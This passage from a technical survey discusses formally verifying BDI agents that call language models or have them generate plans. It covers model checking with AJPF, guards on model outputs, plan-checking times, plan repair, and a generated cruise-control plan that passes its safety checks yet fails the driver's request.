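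A more precise check is possible if the classifier always gives the same answer for the same pair of sentences and the environment uses a limited set of sentences. The verifier could then run the classifier on every pair in advance and check the agent using the stored answers. Ichida and colleagues report about 1,100 pairs for the easier task and 690 for melting, so the table of answers could be small. The proof would hold only for that classifier and those sentences.

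### Calls from inside a plan

In *astra-langchain4j*, a plan fills in a prompt template, often with the agent's beliefs, sends it to a language model and extracts values from the reply. The plans don't change, so only the extracted values are unknown.

Collier and colleagues used the library to have two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, play tic-tac-toe. The models sometimes chose a taken square, and they consistently lost to a program that always takes the first free square. One version of the agent first asked the model whether it was in danger of losing. At one point this version consistently beat the program, but it began losing again when the researchers reran the same code on another day. They did not measure this systematically, and newer models may play much better.

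A model checker could let the call to the language model return any of the nine squares or an unreadable reply. With ten outcomes per move and at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, the checker would quickly find a run where the model picks a taken square. If the programmer adds a guard that replaces such answers with the first free square, the agent never plays on a taken square, whatever the model returns. The agent can still lose, because a free square may be a bad move.

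In another example, the model returns a whole list of actions for stacking blocks. The program carries out each action and waits for confirmation before starting the next. The model produced a correct list for the tower a, b, c, but for the tower b, a, d it returned a list similar to the first. The list is in effect a generated plan without guards, so the agent might wait forever if the list includes a block the gripper can't lift.

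### Writing new plans

Ordinary BDI agents fail when they have no plan for an event. Ciatto and colleagues instead use a language model to generate one. The interpreter builds a prompt from the goal, the agent's beliefs and plans, and the available actions, with descriptions in ordinary language. The model replies in a fixed format, and a parser turns the reply into plans. A programmer can also trigger this process with an action inside a plan.

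New plans may use only actions that the agent already has, but they may introduce new goals and beliefs. Ciatto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach its home on a grid and can perceive only the squares around it. A good result for the goal would be these plans, slightly simplified:

```
+!reach(X) : there_is(X, here).
+!reach(X) : there_is(X, D) <- move(D).
+!reach(X) : not there_is(X, _)
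             <- ?random_free_dir(D); move(D); !reach(X).
```

The first plan does nothing because the agent is already there, the second moves to a neighbouring square, and the third explores. The goal `random_free_dir` is new, so the interpreter has to ask the model for another plan:

```
+?random_free_dir(D) : free(D) & not D = here.
```

These are ordinary BDI plans, so a model checker can examine them before the agent uses them. The last plan contains nothing random, despite its name. Suppose the interpreter returns the first free direction in the order the paper lists them, with north before west and west before east. On an empty grid, the agent walks north to the edge, then west to the corner. It cannot go north or west from there, so it steps east. West is now free again, so it steps back, and it repeats these two steps forever. The model checker would report this loop as a counterexample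 to "the agent eventually reaches home".

If the choice were truly random, the property would still fail in AJPF, as it did for the robot searching for a moving human. A probabilistic model checker would be more useful in that case.

Ciatto and colleagues ran the experiment five times with each of four language models. The agent got home in all five runs with GPT-4.1, three with Claude 3.7, two with DeepSeek V3 and one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty runs on one task are too few to rank the models. The generated plans are more informative because they show what a verifier would have to handle.

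GPT-4.1 introduced an average of one new goal per run. If the agent has no plan for a new goal, the verifier has to assume the agent could take any sequence of permitted actions there, which rules out most proofs. Generating all the missing plans first and checking the complete library is better. The verifier also has to forbid the generated plans from requesting further plans at run time.

DeepSeek V3 introduced an average of 1.6 new beliefs per run. If no sensor or plan ever supplies one of these beliefs, any plan that requires it will never run. Such a plan is useless, though it can't break a safety property. The verifier can detect these plans by comparing the beliefs in each guard with the list of facts that can reach the agent.

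A plan with variables can apply to many situations, so one check covers many uses. All of Gemini 2.5 Pro's plans were general in this sense, but only one in five of DeepSeek V3's were. A library of plans that each fit only one case needs a new check whenever the situation changes.

The check has to cover the whole enlarged plan library, because a new plan may interact with old ones. If the check fails, the scaffold could send the counterexample back to the model and ask for a better plan. Ciatto and colleagues do not do this; they list validation and verification of generated plans as future work.

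### Is there time to check?

Nobody seems to have reported how long it takes to check a generated plan, but the times for small, hand-written programs give some idea. The satellite figures come from Dennis and colleagues, and the platoon figure comes from Kamali and colleagues. The last column shows how far a car would travel during each check.

| Check | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
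| Satellite, no thruster failures | 10 s | 300 m |
| Satellite, one thruster may fail | 7 min 19 s | 13 km |
| Satellite, three thrusters may fail | 1 h 18 min 42 s | 142 km |
| Vehicle in a platoon | about 12 h | 1,300 km |

A car can't wait for any of these checks if it needs the plan to avoid a collision. A satellite could probably spend seven minutes checking how to respond to a broken thruster, but a 79-minute check would take up most of a 90-minute orbit. A planetary rover that can safely stand still could wait for hours.

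The agent can keep running while it waits for a new plan. Because a model may take many seconds to reply, Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan. That intention could also stay suspended while the plan is checked. The cruise controller would continue to brake and accelerate under its original plans, and the driver's new request would wait. The situation may have changed by the time the check is finished, but the interpreter still evaluates the new plan's guard before using it.

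If even this is too slow, the engineer has to rely on code prepared beforehand. This could be a filter that tests each action of the generated plan just before the agent performs it, or a verified agent that vets proposed plans, like the agents that choose the least unethical option.

### Replacing an action that no longer works

The idea of checking a plan again during operation is older than its use with language models. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) propose it in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* for robots whose hardware deteriorates. The agent keeps a model of itself that lists the conditions and expected results of each action. It then handles failures as follows:

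1. The agent compares the actual result of an action with the expected one.
2. After an isolated failure, it tries again. After repeated failures, it marks the action as no longer usable.
3. An automated planner looks for a replacement among the existing actions.
4. If the planner finds none, or only one that takes too much time or energy, a learning algorithm works out a new action description.
5. The planner patches the plan, and AJPF checks it against the safety properties.
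6. The agent uses the patched plan if it passes.

For example, a Mars rover finds its usual route between two points blocked. The planner finds a detour, and AJPF checks the changed plan before the rover sets off.

This position paper reports no implementation or checking times. Stringer and colleagues suggest that a full recheck may not always be necessary if the new action achieves the results of the old one, and leave the exact conditions to future work. One condition may follow from the earlier separation between agent and environment. If the plan still contains the same command and only the way of carrying it out has changed, the agent's program is the same and AJPF would repeat the same search, so engineers only need to re-examine the assumption that the command succeeds. If the patch replaces one command with two, the agent may receive new percepts or switch to another intention between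 them, so the program needs a new check.

Stringer and colleagues also expect that model checking will not need more computation when the agent tracks an action's progress, since this should not add branches. That seems doubtful for a check with random percepts, because if the agent can learn that an action has succeeded, failed or stopped early, the check has to cover each outcome.

The proposal relies on accurate failure reports. Stringer and colleagues consider it unsuitable where learning from failure is dangerous, as with autonomous drones, and think a controlled stop would be safest in such cases. A language model could replace the planner without changing the fifth step, because AJPF's result doesn't depend on what produced the plan.

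### Does the plan do what the user wanted?

Suppose the driver tells the cruise controller to drop back a little and then catch up again. The agent has no plan for this, so a language model writes one:

```
+!drop_back : believes safe <- brake, wait, accelerate.
```

AJPF would reject this plan, which has the same fault as the version of Speed up with its steps reversed. The model tries again:

```
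+!drop_back : believes safe <- brake, wait, !at_speed_limit.
```

This plan passes because it adopts the goal of being at the speed limit instead of accelerating directly, and the original plans for that goal test `safe` first.

However, the driver doesn't get what they asked for. If the car was at the speed limit, braking makes the agent lose the belief `at_speed_limit`. This triggers the Resume plan, which adopts the goal of returning to the limit. Speed up accelerates at once, and the car closes the gap again while the new plan is still waiting. Every safety property holds, so model checking would reveal the problem only if someone had written a property about dropping back, such as "after the request, the agent doesn't accelerate until it believes the gap is larger". The agent has no percept for a larger gap.

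The programmer can write general safety properties in advance that apply to every generated plan, but can't write a property for each goal that users will think of later. Most users can't write temporal logic, although tools such as CAN-verify accept some requirements in fixed English phrases.

The language model could also write the property to be checked. In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, 2026), the model writes reusable plans along with conditions that should hold afterwards, so each plan's result can be checked. But if the model has misunderstood the request, the plan and the condition may contain the same mistake, in which case the check would still pass. A different model, or a person who reads the property in plain language, could catch some of these errors. Translation into formal languages is also unreliable, as the earlier PDDL benchmark showed.

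A model can also succeed despite a misunderstanding. In Ciatto and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 reached home every time, but on average it used one existing goal per run in a way that did not match the goal's description. Verifying only that it reached home would not have revealed this.

### Should a symbolic program stay in charge?

Ricci, Mariani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Cognitive Hourglass* that people need concepts such as beliefs, goals and plans to understand, design and control agents, whatever technology the agents use underneath. They compare these concepts to the narrow neck of an hourglass. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* agrees, and warns against "eliminativism", the tendency to drop such concepts because a language model seems to work without them. But it accepts that dropping them may do no harm in simple systems with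 few agents. Both papers offer arguments, not measurements, and both come from researchers in the agent programming community.

The best evidence in these papers that human-written plans help is how much NatBDI's score on the melting task rose with only 13 of them. However, the comparison was with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, not with a current language model acting on its own.

However, the 13 plans in the same experiment did not cover every variation, such as a broken stove. Ciatto and colleagues say the main limitation of BDI agents is that the programmer has to anticipate every situation. Bădică and colleagues make a similar point about the expert systems of the 1980s. Developers could follow the reasoning of these "glass box" systems step by step, but the systems failed on questions outside their rules. The main obstacle to wider use was writing down enough knowledge by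 hand. This criticism concerns expert systems, not BDI programs, but people also have to write a BDI program's plan library.

Generating plans with a language model reduces the programmer's work but does not eliminate it. Ciatto and colleagues still expect programmers to write the initial plans and to describe what the goals, beliefs and actions mean so that the model can use them. Checking the generated plans also requires someone to write the properties to be checked and list the percepts.

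A symbolic program can also be in charge without restricting what the language model does. A programmer could write an agent with a single plan whose guard is always true and whose body asks a language model for the next action and performs it. This would be a valid BDI program, but a model checker could prove only properties that hold for any sequence of actions. What can be proved depends on how much the guards and plan bodies restrict the model's choices, and every restriction that helps the proof also rules out some actions that might have been useful. None of these papers measures that trade-off by giving the same language model the same tasks with and without a symbolic program in charge.
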